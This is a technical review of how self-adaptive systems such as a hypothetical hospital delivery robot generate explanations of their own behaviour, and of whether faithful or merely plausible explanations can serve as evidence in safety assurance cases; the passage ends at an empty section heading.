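# Self-explanation by autonomous systems that work with people, and its value as safety evidence

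## Adaptive systems, explanations and assurance cases

A self-adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour or structure during operation, in response to what it observes. Engineers build such systems for driving, factory work, search and rescue, and care. Each change is called an adaptation. For example, a drone may abandon its mission because its battery is low, or a robot may hand its task to a person. Observers often can't see the reason for an adaptation, so some systems produce a self-explanation, an account of their own behaviour, while they run. A person working with the system may use that account to decide what to do next. A safety regulator may read the same account months later, in a file meant to show that the system is fit for use, and it may be of very little value there even if it helped the person a good deal.

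### How a system adapts

Engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which performs the task, and a managing system, which observes and adjusts the managed system. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) treats this division as one of two defining principles. The other is that the system reaches its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human intervention.

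The managing system commonly runs a four-step loop that originated at IBM: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The loop is known as MAPE, or MAPE-K when it includes the store of knowledge that the steps share. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates it with a drone. The monitor step observes the drone and its surroundings, the analyse step finds that the battery is low and triggers an adaptation, the plan step works out a safe landing in place of the mission, and the execute step carries out the plan.

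A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. (Researchers have worked on real ones for some time. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes software that lets a hospital robot treat people differently from objects when steering around them.) The hypothetical robot normally travels at one metre per second, detects people with a camera, and estimates its position by matching laser scans against a stored floor map. When it detects a person within four metres, it slows to 0.3 metres per second, and if people fill the corridor, it takes another route. It also slows when its position estimate degrades because the scans no longer fit the map. If the estimate does not recover, the robot stops and hands the delivery to a nurse. So when a nurse sees the robot slow down, the cause could be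 either a nearby person or a degraded position estimate.

In the loop, the robot monitors by collecting scans, images and wheel readings. It analyses them by checking for people and by comparing the error in its position estimate with a limit. It plans by choosing between a lower speed, a detour and a handover, and it executes by sending new commands to the motors. The shared knowledge includes the floor map, the speed limits and the outcomes of earlier runs. In *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025) adopt an extended loop from the European project RoboSAPIENS, which adds a step called "Legitimate" between plan and execute to verify that the plan is safe. In the hospital, that step might reject a detour past the operating theatres. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) lists a fleet of mobile robots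 similar to the delivery robot among the RoboSAPIENS test cases. One planner picks the fleet's routes, and another keeps adjusting each robot's path around moving obstacles.

Someone who does part of the managing system's work is "in the loop", and someone who watches and steps in only when necessary is "on the loop". A ward nurse is mostly on the loop. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) separates designs for transparency, where people must understand the system's actions and intentions, from designs for collaboration, where people contribute their own expertise, for instance by correcting the system's errors. The nurse must understand some of what the system is doing before she can correct its errors. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, relays a set of rules for machines that work in teams,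 including that a machine must be predictable and must signal its status and intentions to its teammates. An adaptive robot is harder to predict because it changes its behaviour unprompted, so its teammates have to rely more on its signals.

### What counts as a self-explanation

Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, imagine a passenger in an autonomous car who asks why the car is leaving the highway. There may be a traffic jam ahead, or the car may have reached its destination or need fuel. The passenger cannot tell which reason is correct just by watching what the car does.

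An explanation has to connect a system's behaviour to its cause. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of the field, defines self-explainability as the ability to "generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". In this account, an explanation links the grounds (the features of the situation that mattered), the cause (the reason that follows from them) and the effects (the steps the system then took). The delivery robot, for example, could explain that a person is three metres ahead, so the rule for people applies and it has slowed to 0.3 metres per second. A ranking of the inputs that carried most weight does not qualify on its own, because the user still has to work out the reason.

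The definition uses two terms broadly. "At runtime" covers an explanation given during the action, one given shortly after it, and a forensic one that an investigator draws from the system long afterwards. "Self" allows one part of the system to decide and another to explain. Beyer and colleagues even accept an external component that does the explaining, provided it counts as a module of the extended system. This is sensible engineering, but a component that writes explanations may have only partial access to the component that makes decisions.

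A local explanation covers a single event, such as why the robot slowed outside ward 6 at ten past two. A global explanation describes what the system can and cannot do in general, for example that it detects people who stand or walk but often misses a patient lying on a trolley. Most safety claims are global, but Beyer and colleagues class self-explanation as local, while allowing that global information can give it context.

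Explanations also differ in where they come from. If the robot picks its speed from a table of a dozen rules, an engineer can read the table and trace any decision through it, which makes the model interpretable. A learned controller is a decision rule obtained by training on data or experience, usually a neural network. Nobody can read a reason off its numerical weights, so engineers run a separate method after the decision to work out what probably drove it. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. A robot that checks its log a week later to report which rule fired is not giving a post-hoc explanation, because it doesn't need a separate method to work out the reason.

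Interpretability is no guarantee either. Beyer and colleagues regard it as passive, since a rule table on a screen explains nothing to a nurse until somebody turns it into an explanation for her. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that a claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this. The robot's rule table has a simpler version of the same problem, because it shows exactly what happens once the robot has detected a person but not how the camera software detects one.

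### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg focus on two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what caused the behaviour, and plausibility is how right it seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. Blumreiter and colleagues describe earlier work in which a neural network translated an agent's situation and action into the kind of reason a human would give. These "rationalisations" need not reflect the real decision process at all. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises a similar concern about modern language models, arguing that the way developers train them favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

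Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A hospital that asks its nurses whether the robot's messages make sense therefore learns only whether the messages are plausible.

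Researchers have not settled on another way to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a neural network's decision process directly, so they use proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary by task and model, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model. Instead of asking whether a method is faithful, they propose asking how faithful it is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs. This suits safety work rather well because it could help identify where explanations are unreliable. For example, the delivery robot's messages might be faithful in most corridors but misleading in one.

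### What an assurance case contains

Safety engineers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. The international standard, in BSI's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), adds that the case must be auditable. The assessor is the person or body that judges the case, such as a regulator or an independent reviewer.

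A claim is a statement that may be true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or some other observation, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The context limits where the claim applies. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, which holds *unless* there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A fragment for the delivery robot, with the context written into the claim, could run:

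- Claim: in the corridors of wards 5 to 8, by day, the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second before it comes within two metres of a person.
- Argument: a robot that detects every person at four metres, and brakes on each detection, will have slowed in time.
- Evidence: in 200 trial runs outside ward 6, the robot slowed in time for a walking volunteer on every run.
- Defeater: unless it slowed for another reason, such as the glass doors outside ward 6, which confuse the laser and degrade the position estimate.

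Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, would call this an undercutting defeater because it challenges whether the trial results support the claim, without disputing the results themselves. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a video of the robot passing a visitor at full speed outside ward 8. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported until the team has resolved its defeaters, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used way of drawing assurance arguments, states that the notation does not establish that what it records is true.

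### Two uses for one explanation

The glass doors show why an assessor might want explanations. The trials establish that the robot slowed but not why, so they cannot establish whether it will slow outside ward 8, where there are no glass doors. If the robot correctly explained why it slowed on each run, the developer could quickly resolve the defeater. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research centre in York, lists justifying a particular decision to a regulator among its reasons for making systems explainable, along with correcting errors, improving performance and discovering what a system has learned. In an account published by the University of York, researchers in SAX, a project on autonomous vehicles, propose that explanations generated after a crash could serve as evidence of its causes. These explanations would include the road users and signs the vehicle observed and the rules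 it acted on.

The other, more immediate use of an explanation is to help the person working beside the system to act well at the time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a program that advises controllers, distinguishes the needs of the supervising controller from those of the regulator. The controller has to judge whether a particular clearance is safe at that moment, while the regulator needs evidence that the program's behaviour can be explained in terms of established operational standards.

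Suppose the delivery robot shows "Slowing: person ahead" on its screen as it nears a nurse outside ward 6. She keeps to the wall and the robot passes slowly. Suppose also that a separate language component wrote the message from the camera picture and the speed, without access to the controller, and that the controller had missed the nurse and slowed the robot because of the doors. The message is just as useful to the nurse, but it gives the assessor the wrong reason for the slowing, which is what the assessor needs to know.

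Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary program that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly drove each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although no highlight reflects how the program reached its answer. Better performance with explanations therefore shows that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct answers, but not that the explanations are faithful.

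Bloomfield and Rushby supply a way to put a figure on the difference. Evidence, they insist, has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they recommend takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, P(e|c), and if it is false, P(e|¬c), and computes

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)).

Suppose the claim is that the robot slowed because it detected the person, and the evidence is the message on the screen. If the message comes straight from the controller's record of which rule fired, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05, giving a measure of 0.9. If the language component writes "person ahead" whenever somebody is in the picture, they might be 0.95 and 0.90, and the measure falls to about 0.03. The message has the same wording in both cases and is equally useful to the nurse. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer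 rough grades such as low, medium and high.

Even a faithful explanation leaves much of the safety claim unsupported. It may accurately report a dangerous rule. The robot also explains itself only when it adapts. If it fails to detect a person and has no other reason to slow down, it does not adapt, so the record of explanations will omit the event the assessor most needs to know about.

Some safety claims depend on how well explanations work for people. If the claim is that nurses take over a stalled delivery within a minute, the right test is a trial with nurses, and the effect of the robot's message on them is part of the evidence. However, the claim that the robot detects people in time needs evidence about the robot itself.

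## How a system builds an explanation from its own models and records

The message on the delivery robot's screen was good evidence when it came from the controller's own log, but nearly worthless when a separate component guessed it from a picture. Most engineering work on self-explanation falls between these two cases. The system keeps an internal description of its own behaviour, called an explanation model, and builds each explanation from it. An explanation can be only as accurate as the model or record behind it, so it matters a good deal where the model came from and whether anybody keeps it up to date.

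### The MAB-EX loop

Blumreiter and colleagues proposed MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), a design that several later projects have adopted. It is based on the MAPE loop but ends with an explanation instead of a change in behaviour. Engineers can add MAB-EX to almost any computing system, adaptive or not.

Suppose the delivery robot is heading to ward 7 at 2:06. People fill the corridor outside ward 6, so the robot turns round and takes the longer route past radiology.

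The monitor phase collects the camera's count of people, the error in the position estimate, the planned route and the commands to the motors. It may also keep a history of the user's questions and the system's earlier answers. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest watching the user's face for signs that an explanation has not satisfied them.

In the analyse phase, the system uses these data to decide whether anything needs explaining. An explanation may be needed because a nurse has asked for one or because the system's behaviour differs from what it has done before. Here the robot has left its usual route without an instruction, so the system passes the event "changed route at 14:06" to the next phase, along with the surrounding data.

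In the build phase, the system looks up the event in its explanation model, which links the system's actions to their possible causes. The simplest version is a tree with the event at the root. Each branch holds a possible reason and a condition the system can check, such as more than six people in the corridor, a locked door ahead or a low battery. The system keeps the branches whose conditions hold. The output is an internal chain (seven people counted, corridor blocked, detour chosen) that still needs translating.

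The explain phase translates the chain using a recipient model, which describes what a person or group wants to know, in how much detail and in what form. The nurse on ward 7 might see "Corridor outside ward 6 is full. Arriving two minutes late." A technician might get the people count, the limit and the estimated times for both routes. The recipient can also be another robot, which could read the chain in a machine format and avoid the corridor. The seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) includes a working group's example of why this step needs its own model. A car's navigation system leaves the motorway because of an accident ahead. The log of traffic messages explains the detour perfectly to an engineer but is no use to an average driver, although it contains the same information as a warning symbol on the map.

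Both models can go out of date, so MAB-EX includes a component that updates them. If a fire drill sends the robot on a detour and the tree has no branch for fire drills, the build phase cannot produce an explanation. An engineer or a learning algorithm can add the branch afterwards, so that the robot can explain that detour in retrospect or the next one when it happens.

Blumreiter and colleagues like the tree because it does not depend on how engineers implemented the system. It only reads variables, so engineers can add it to a finished product. But this also weakens it as evidence, because the tree does not track how the system made its decision. A condition that holds shows only that its branch is, in their phrase, a "plausible reason". Suppose the corridor was full and the door at its far end was locked, and the planner reacted to the door. Both conditions hold, so if the tree's designer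 put crowds first, the nurse reads about the crowd, which was there but did not cause the detour.

Blumreiter and colleagues also sketch a more ambitious explanation model, made of small executable rules that they call scenarios. In their example, roadworks narrow a road, and cars must register with a controller before they pass. One driver has to stop although the road ahead looks clear. The system explains that another car is coming through from the far side and that a priority vehicle has registered. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle has registered, the system searches its past states for the event that made this true and finds that an emergency vehicle signed in. In principle, it could also run the scenarios forward to estimate when the driver may go.

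Engineers can use the same scenarios to control the system and to explain it. That would solve the problem of the locked door, because the rule that supplied the reason would also have produced the behaviour. If the scenarios exist only in the explanation layer, they are a second description of the system, which somebody has to keep consistent with the control software. Even when the scenarios are shared, the reason is a comment that an engineer typed beside the rule, and a later engineer can change the rule without updating the comment.

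### Records of each adaptation

The adaptation software can avoid much of this by writing a record as it decides. *Comprehensible Decisions in Complex Self-Adaptive Systems* (Klös, Göthel and Glesner, 2018) describes a method meant to produce adaptation decisions that are close to optimal and that people can still follow. It relies on timed adaptation rules, each with a condition, an action, an expected effect and a time by which the effect should appear. *Explainable Self-Learning Self-Adaptive Systems* (Klös, 2019) gives an example rule for a delivery drone. If the remaining route is at least as long as the battery's range, the drone slows down. The expected effect is that, after a set number of seconds, the route will be within range and the estimated delivery time will be later.

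Whenever the system applies a rule, it stores the details in what Klös calls an explanation base. For the delivery robot's detour, an entry might contain:

- Trigger: the predicted delivery time rose above the ten-minute goal.
- Context: seven people in the corridor, position error four centimetres, battery at 80 per cent.
- Rule chosen: if more than six people fill the corridor for ten seconds, take the next shortest route.
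- Expected effect: arrival within ten minutes.
- Actual effect: arrival after eleven minutes.

The system can use such an entry to explain why it had to adapt, why it chose this option, what it assumed and what happened as a result. The last of these is unusual, and useful to an assessor, because it shows the predicted outcome next to the actual one, which makes it easy to spot a rule whose predictions are repeatedly wrong.

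The system also uses this comparison to learn. It can split an inaccurate rule into narrower ones, so that the robot might come to expect a slower detour during visiting hours. It can also find new rules by simulation. In either case, the explanation base keeps the original rule (if there was one), the evidence for the change and the result. For rules learned in simulation, it also stores the score the learning algorithm was set to maximise and the models it used. Those models will have changed by the time anybody asks for an explanation, so keeping these records directly addresses the problem of the outdated explanation model.

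The record is faithful to the software's decision because the software that chose the rule also logged the choice, but it repeats any errors in the data the software used. If reflections in the glass doors made the robot count seven visitors instead of three, the record would correctly report why the robot turned round but give the wrong number of visitors. The recorded trigger may also explain little. In the seminar report by Greenyer and colleagues, Klös distinguishes the trigger of an adaptation from its cause, and suggests that comparing many records of the same adaptation might reveal the cause. An engineer can learn little from one slowdown outside ward 6 with a high position error, but forty of them at the same spot would be a good reason to inspect the doors. So far only experts in self-adaptive software can read the entries, and Klös left translating them into ordinary language to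 future work.

Records also take up space. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, in *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*, report that some earlier systems compressed their histories so heavily that users could no longer see what a decision was based on. They store the history as a graph that changes over time, which people can query while the system runs or after it has stopped. They do this partly because systems that plan ahead can look wrong at first. Their test system copies data between servers and switches between a cheap network layout and a more reliable one. It can't directly observe how well it is meeting its goals, so it relies on estimates and looks several steps ahead. To tell a poor decision from a reasonable risk, an engineer needs to see the estimates the system held at the time as well as the outcome.

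Parra-Ullauri and colleagues suggest keeping only a recent window of the history to limit storage during live use. That would suit the nurse, who asks within seconds, but it could be a serious problem for a regulator who arrives three months after an accident. Choosing the length of the window is therefore a safety decision.

### Paths through the design specification

Engineers often write a formal model of a safety-critical system's behaviour before building it, so that they can prove properties of that behaviour. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) propose reusing this model to build explanations. Their model is a timed automaton, a diagram of states joined by transitions, with clocks that measure how long the system has spent in a state. A transition has a guard condition, which must be true before the system can take the transition, and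 usually an action. A state can have an invariant, a condition that must stay true while the system remains in that state.

To extract the reasons for each action, the engineer collects the guard on its transition and the invariant of the state where the transition starts. A backward search through the automaton then finds every chain of reasons that could lead to the action, and these chains form a tree. At runtime, the build phase of MAB-EX finds the current state and follows the chain that matches the monitored events.

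Schwammberger and Klös use the example of a controller for an autonomous car at a crossing. The car broadcasts its priority, which rises the longer it waits, and compares it with the priorities of other cars. If no other car has priority and the path is clear, the car prepares to turn. It aborts if another vehicle arrives whose priority is at least s higher, where s is a set margin. The first explanation model, EM1, contains the reasons for every action, including internal ones such as adding one to a counter of aborted turns. EM2 leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the purpose of the explanation, and EM3 leaves out whatever the type of recipient does not need. For a passenger, only starting and aborting the turn remain. EM4 adds plain words and outside knowledge, and EM5 adapts the result to one individual.

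An assessor would want an early version and a passenger a late one. The counter of aborted turns disappears at EM2 because a passenger has no use for it, but an investigator might look at it first. The added words can also mislead. The automaton contains only numbers, and a person supplies the knowledge that a priority higher by s means an emergency vehicle. If a software fault gave an ordinary van a very high priority, the explanation would follow the automaton's chain of reasons faithfully but falsely tell the passenger that an emergency vehicle had the right of way.

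Schwammberger and Klös assume that the model covers every possible behaviour and describes each one correctly. If it is incomplete, the system can explain only part of what it does. If it is incorrect, the explanations will probably be wrong too, although they note that a wrong explanation could help engineers find the error in the model. Both assumptions are hard to maintain in a system that changes itself. If the delivery robot learns to turn round for five people instead of seven, an explanation model extracted before the change has no path for a detour with six people in the corridor, or may link the detour to another reason whose condition happens to hold. Schwammberger and Klös propose repeating the extraction after each change, but they leave the technique to future work and have not yet implemented any part of the process.

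Like the robot's rule table, a timed automaton doesn't show how a learned component works. In a model of the delivery robot, the camera's entire neural network would probably be represented by a single guard, "person detected", and every chain of reasons would end there. To trace the reasons further, engineers need methods that examine the network itself.

### Causal models and goal models

Some researchers build the model of causes directly. Beyer and colleagues describe one such system, made by Kridalukmana and colleagues for a driving simulator. It uses a causal Bayesian network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each link has a probability. The network represents what the car is aware of and how that leads to its behaviour. An explanation appears in the simulator's video whenever an event calls for one.

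The arrows are difficult to get right because methods that learn from data typically capture correlations, which need not be causes (as Beyer and colleagues note). If the delivery robot makes most of its detours between two and four in the afternoon, a network trained on its logs could easily learn that visiting hours cause detours, although the planner responds only to the number of people. The explanation would be right on most afternoons but fail on an evening when a choir fills the corridor. Al-Falouji and colleagues, whose example is an autonomous passenger ferry, want systems to use special causal learning methods for this reason, but Beyer and colleagues describe their work as a roadmap.

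A goal model starts from the system's purpose. The first example in *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, by Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues, is a robot vacuum cleaner. It can clean at night, when electricity is cheap but somebody might trip over it, or in the daytime, when the flat is empty. The designers choose night cleaning by assuming that there is no tripping hazard at night. The paper calls this working assumption a "claim", but it is not the conclusion of a safety argument. The claim is divided into parts that the robot can check while it works: the light level stays constant, and nothing knocks into the robot. If either part is false, the whole claim is false, and the robot switches to daytime cleaning. When the owners complain about the electricity bill, the robot could explain that it must avoid tripping people and that they keep getting up at night and turning on the lights.

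The second example is GridStix, a network of flood sensors on the River Ribble in England. Its designers chose WiFi for high water because laboratory tests suggested that Bluetooth would leave too many sensors cut off. They recorded the assumption that Bluetooth was too risky and had the system monitor whether it held. In simulations, the system sometimes collected enough data to show that Bluetooth was no worse, so it dropped the assumption and switched to Bluetooth. With 30 per cent cloud cover over its solar panels, the network ran for about 250 hours instead of 180. Bencomo and colleagues build the explanation from *what* changed (the network lasted longer), *how* (Bluetooth replaced WiFi) and the *history* of monitoring data that overturned the assumption.

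There is good reason to think this explanation is faithful, because the system uses the goal model to make the decision. When the assumption proves false, the system re-evaluates its goals and changes the radio based on the result. The engineers don't need a second model that could stop matching the first. However, the simulations tested only whether the adaptation helped the network survive. They did not test explanations on anyone, and Beyer and colleagues classify the proposal as purely conceptual.

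This approach is limited by what the model covers. Designers fix the goals and the available strategies in advance, and Bencomo and colleagues deliberately exclude changes that nobody could have foreseen. The system also monitors stand-ins for what its designers care about. The vacuum cleaner, for example, detects light rather than people. If headlights sweep across the ceiling every night, it will switch to daytime cleaning and wrongly report that its owners getting up was the reason.

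### EASE: explaining how a team will fare

A hospital manager may care more about whether a robot will get a patient to the doctor in time than about why it turned left. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues built EASE to predict and explain such outcomes (*Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2023). In their scenario, a robot escorts a patient to a waiting room, follows a doctor to a storage room and then to an analysis room with the equipment, and then brings the patient in. The scenario succeeds if all of this happens within a time limit.

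The model represents the patient, the doctor, the robot, its battery and the software that coordinates them as automata with random elements. The patient tires while walking and sometimes ignores instructions. When told to walk, a "focused" patient starts with probability 0.99 and a "nominal" one with probability 0.95. Seven factors vary, including the patient's health, the doctor's starting position and the robot's speed.

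A statistical model checker estimates the probability of success for any setting of the seven factors by running many simulations. The estimate is rigorous but takes 436 seconds on average, far too long for a decision on the ward. So Bersani and colleagues ran the checker in advance on 1,000 random settings. They used half of the results to train and compare six kinds of classifier (programs that learn to predict success or failure). They used the other half to test the best classifier, which makes a prediction in 72 millionths of a second.

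Two further methods explain the classifier's predictions. One shows how a single factor affects the predictions in general by averaging over all the other factors. For example, the probability of success drops below 0.05 when the patient is inattentive. The other, LIME, explains a single prediction by making small changes to the setting and fitting a simple formula to the classifier's responses. In one case, the robot was moving at 40 centimetres per second and the predicted chance of success was 0.028. LIME identified the low speed as the main reason. When Bersani and colleagues changed only the speed, raising it to 85 centimetres per second, the prediction rose to 0.969. The slow model checker gave ranges that contained both figures, 0 to 0.1 and 0.87 to 0.97.

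This is better evidence than most explanations have, because the researchers changed only the supposed cause and an independent method confirmed that the outcome changed with it. But it is one example, and it establishes the cause only inside the simulated hospital, since the evaluation used no physical robot. LIME explains the classifier, which approximates the model checker, which analyses a model of a ward. If real patients tire faster than the simulated ones, the explanation will still be faithful to the classifier but may be wrong about a real patient.

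The classifier also makes mistakes. Bersani and colleagues put its rates of false positives and false negatives below 0.03, but they divide each kind of error by the total number of predictions. For safety, the more useful figure is the share of failing scenarios in which the classifier predicted success, which was 13 of 307, or about 4 per cent. In each of those cases, an operator would also have received an explanation of why the scenario would succeed. Bersani and colleagues sensibly advise designers to check any promising setting with the model checker before relying on it.

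EASE explains how a mission will turn out, not why the robot acted as it did, so it isn't quite self-explanation. *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, an earlier paper on the same framework by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, lists as open questions how the machine could explain itself to people and how to produce formally verified explanations at scale.

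### How far the field has got

Beyer and colleagues published the first systematic review of self-explanation in June 2026. They searched four digital libraries, as of April 2025, and found 507 papers. Screening by title, abstract and keywords left 154, and a full reading left 105. Only 24 of these met their definition of self-explanation. Most of the others dealt with explainable AI in the usual sense, such as ranking the inputs that mattered to a classifier. The review also excluded papers on systems that only log their history. Beyer and colleagues searched for terms such as "self-explanation" and "self-diagnosis", so they may have missed similar work under other names. EASE, for instance, is not among the 24.

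They also propose six levels of self-explanation, loosely modelled on the levels of vehicle autonomy. The right-hand column applies them to the delivery robot.

| Level | What the system can do | The delivery robot's detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It gives no explanation | The robot turns round in silence |
| 1 | An explanation exists, and people can retrieve it at runtime | A technician looks up the reason |
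| 2 | It recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted | The reason appears on the screen as the robot turns |
| 3 | It tailors explanations to different groups | The nurse and the technician get different versions |
| 4 | It adapts explanations to specific needs or elaborates on request | The nurse asks a follow-up question and gets an answer |
| 5 | It explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone relevant | The robot can also explain what it would do if the lift failed |

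No working system exceeds level 2. Five reach it by the review's classification, including the driving simulator, a smart home and a model car that sorts its own anomalies into known causes. Another eight are at level 1, and the remaining eleven are concepts or theory. Beyer and colleagues say only MAB-EX reaches level 4 as a concept, and that its implementation is far below that. Only one of the 24 papers comes from medicine, although explainable AI is popular there.

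These levels measure how well a system delivers explanations, but not how faithful the explanations are. The language component that wrote "Slowing: person ahead" from a camera picture could qualify for level 2 without any access to the controller. With a little more work on the wording, it could reach level 3, above every working system in the review. An assessor who sees a level quoted in a safety case therefore learns very little about whether the explanations are true.

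Beyer and colleagues found no standard for evaluating self-explanations, and researchers mostly choose whatever measure suits their own system. Some of the 24 papers consider accuracy or fidelity, but none examines robustness, meaning whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. Robustness is an obvious thing to check in an explanation model full of thresholds, for instance by injecting small faults into the sensor data. Suppose the robot turns round because of a locked door while the camera's count flickers between six and seven people. The decision is the same each time, but a tree that checks for crowds first would give the door as the reason at one moment and the crowd at the next.

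## Deciding when to explain and what to tell a human partner

A system with a good explanation model still has to decide when to use it. MAB-EX explains when it detects unusual behaviour or a question from the user, but explanations take time to read, and a nurse can't watch her patient while she is reading a screen. Some researchers therefore treat explaining as one of the actions a system can choose, and have the system calculate whether the expected benefit justifies the demand on the user's attention.

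### Explaining as an action

*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a news website that may come under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests until ordinary readers can't get through. The website adapts on its own, but a human operator can contribute expertise that the software lacks. Explaining the software's decisions may help the operator contribute effectively, though it also delays the operator's next action. The system therefore includes an explanation in its adaptation strategy only if doing so improves the expected result.

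Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, apply the same idea to an operator who supervises the system and intervenes when a decision looks wrong. They describe an explanation by its content, effect and cost. The costs they consider are delay and the possibility that the operator makes a bad judgement.

To calculate the effect, the system needs a model of the person. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan had already built one in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, based on opportunity, willingness and capability. Roughly, these cover whether the operator is in a position to do the task, whether they will agree to do it, and how likely they are to succeed. Training, stress and fatigue can affect the last two. Their test system collects readings from wind towers and solar panels. When new devices overload its processors, the system can quickly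 activate another processor automatically, but can attach only the new devices to it. A human operator can redistribute all the devices, which uses the hardware better but takes much longer. The better choice depends partly on the operator's state.

The calculation uses a stochastic game, a model in which several players choose actions and chance decides some of the outcomes. For the delivery robot, the players could be the robot, the nurse and their surroundings. Each state would record where the robot is, whether the nurse is free and whether she has read a message. Each action leads to new states with given probabilities, and some states or actions carry rewards or penalties, such as a penalty for each second of delay. A program called a probabilistic model checker (Li and colleagues used PRISM-games) analyses the game and finds the strategy with the highest expected reward. If that strategy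 includes an explanation, the system gives it.

In the news website example in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020), whether the system should explain depends on the operator's capability and the resources needed to generate the explanation. This result is sensible, but engineers supply the benefit of explaining as an input to the model. *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (2022) describes a web services case study that uses this approach and notes that it assumes an explanation can raise a person's chance of success. A model checker can calculate exactly what follows from that assumption but can't test it.

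### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot turns round outside ward 6, and a nurse sees it going the wrong way. The detour is correct, but 30 per cent of the time she overrides it and sends the robot back, which wastes 40 seconds. A message explaining the detour takes 5 seconds to read and cuts these mistaken overrides to 10 per cent. After a few months she knows the robot better and makes the mistake only 15 per cent of the time without a message. With a message, the rate is still 10 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

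| | New to the robot | Knows the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a message | 0.30 × 40 = 12 seconds | 0.15 × 40 = 6 seconds |
| Expected loss with a message | 0.10 × 40 + 5 = 9 seconds | 0.10 × 40 + 5 = 9 seconds |
| Effect of explaining | Gains 3 seconds | Loses 3 seconds |

Explaining is worthwhile when (p₀ − p₁) × L > c, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a mistake without and with the message, L is the time lost to a mistake and c is the time spent reading. If a nurse takes 5 seconds to read a robot's message and a mistake loses 40 seconds, the message has to prevent at least one mistake for every eight times it is shown. If nurses who read it still go wrong 10 per cent of the time, it helps only when they would otherwise go wrong more than 22.5 per cent of the time. If the robot can't tell which nurse it has met, it should explain when more than half of the nurses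 on the shift are new to it. Schwammberger and Klös also expect people to want fewer explanations as they gain experience, and suggest letting them hide certain types.

This calculation leaves out what the nurse learns. If reading the messages brought her error rate down to 15 per cent, their value should include some of the benefit from every later detour that she handles without a message. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, count better knowledge of the system among the possible effects of an explanation. A stochastic game can include this effect if its states record what the nurse has learned, because it adds up rewards over many steps.

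More seriously, the calculation counts only one kind of mistake. Suppose that one detour in a hundred is wrong and delays the medicine by half an hour. The nurse catches 80 per cent of these errors without a message, but only 60 per cent with one, because the message reassures her. The additional misses add an average of 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,800 = 3.6 seconds of delay per detour, which is more than the 3 seconds the message gained. Li and colleagues count this sort of bad judgement as a drawback. The effect is also hard to estimate, because a hospital would have to observe a great many detours to see enough wrong ones.

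The robot should log its explanations even when it doesn't display them, because a log entry takes none of the nurse's time. If it logged only the explanations it displayed, an assessor would find very little about the detours that experienced nurses no longer question.

### Choosing the content

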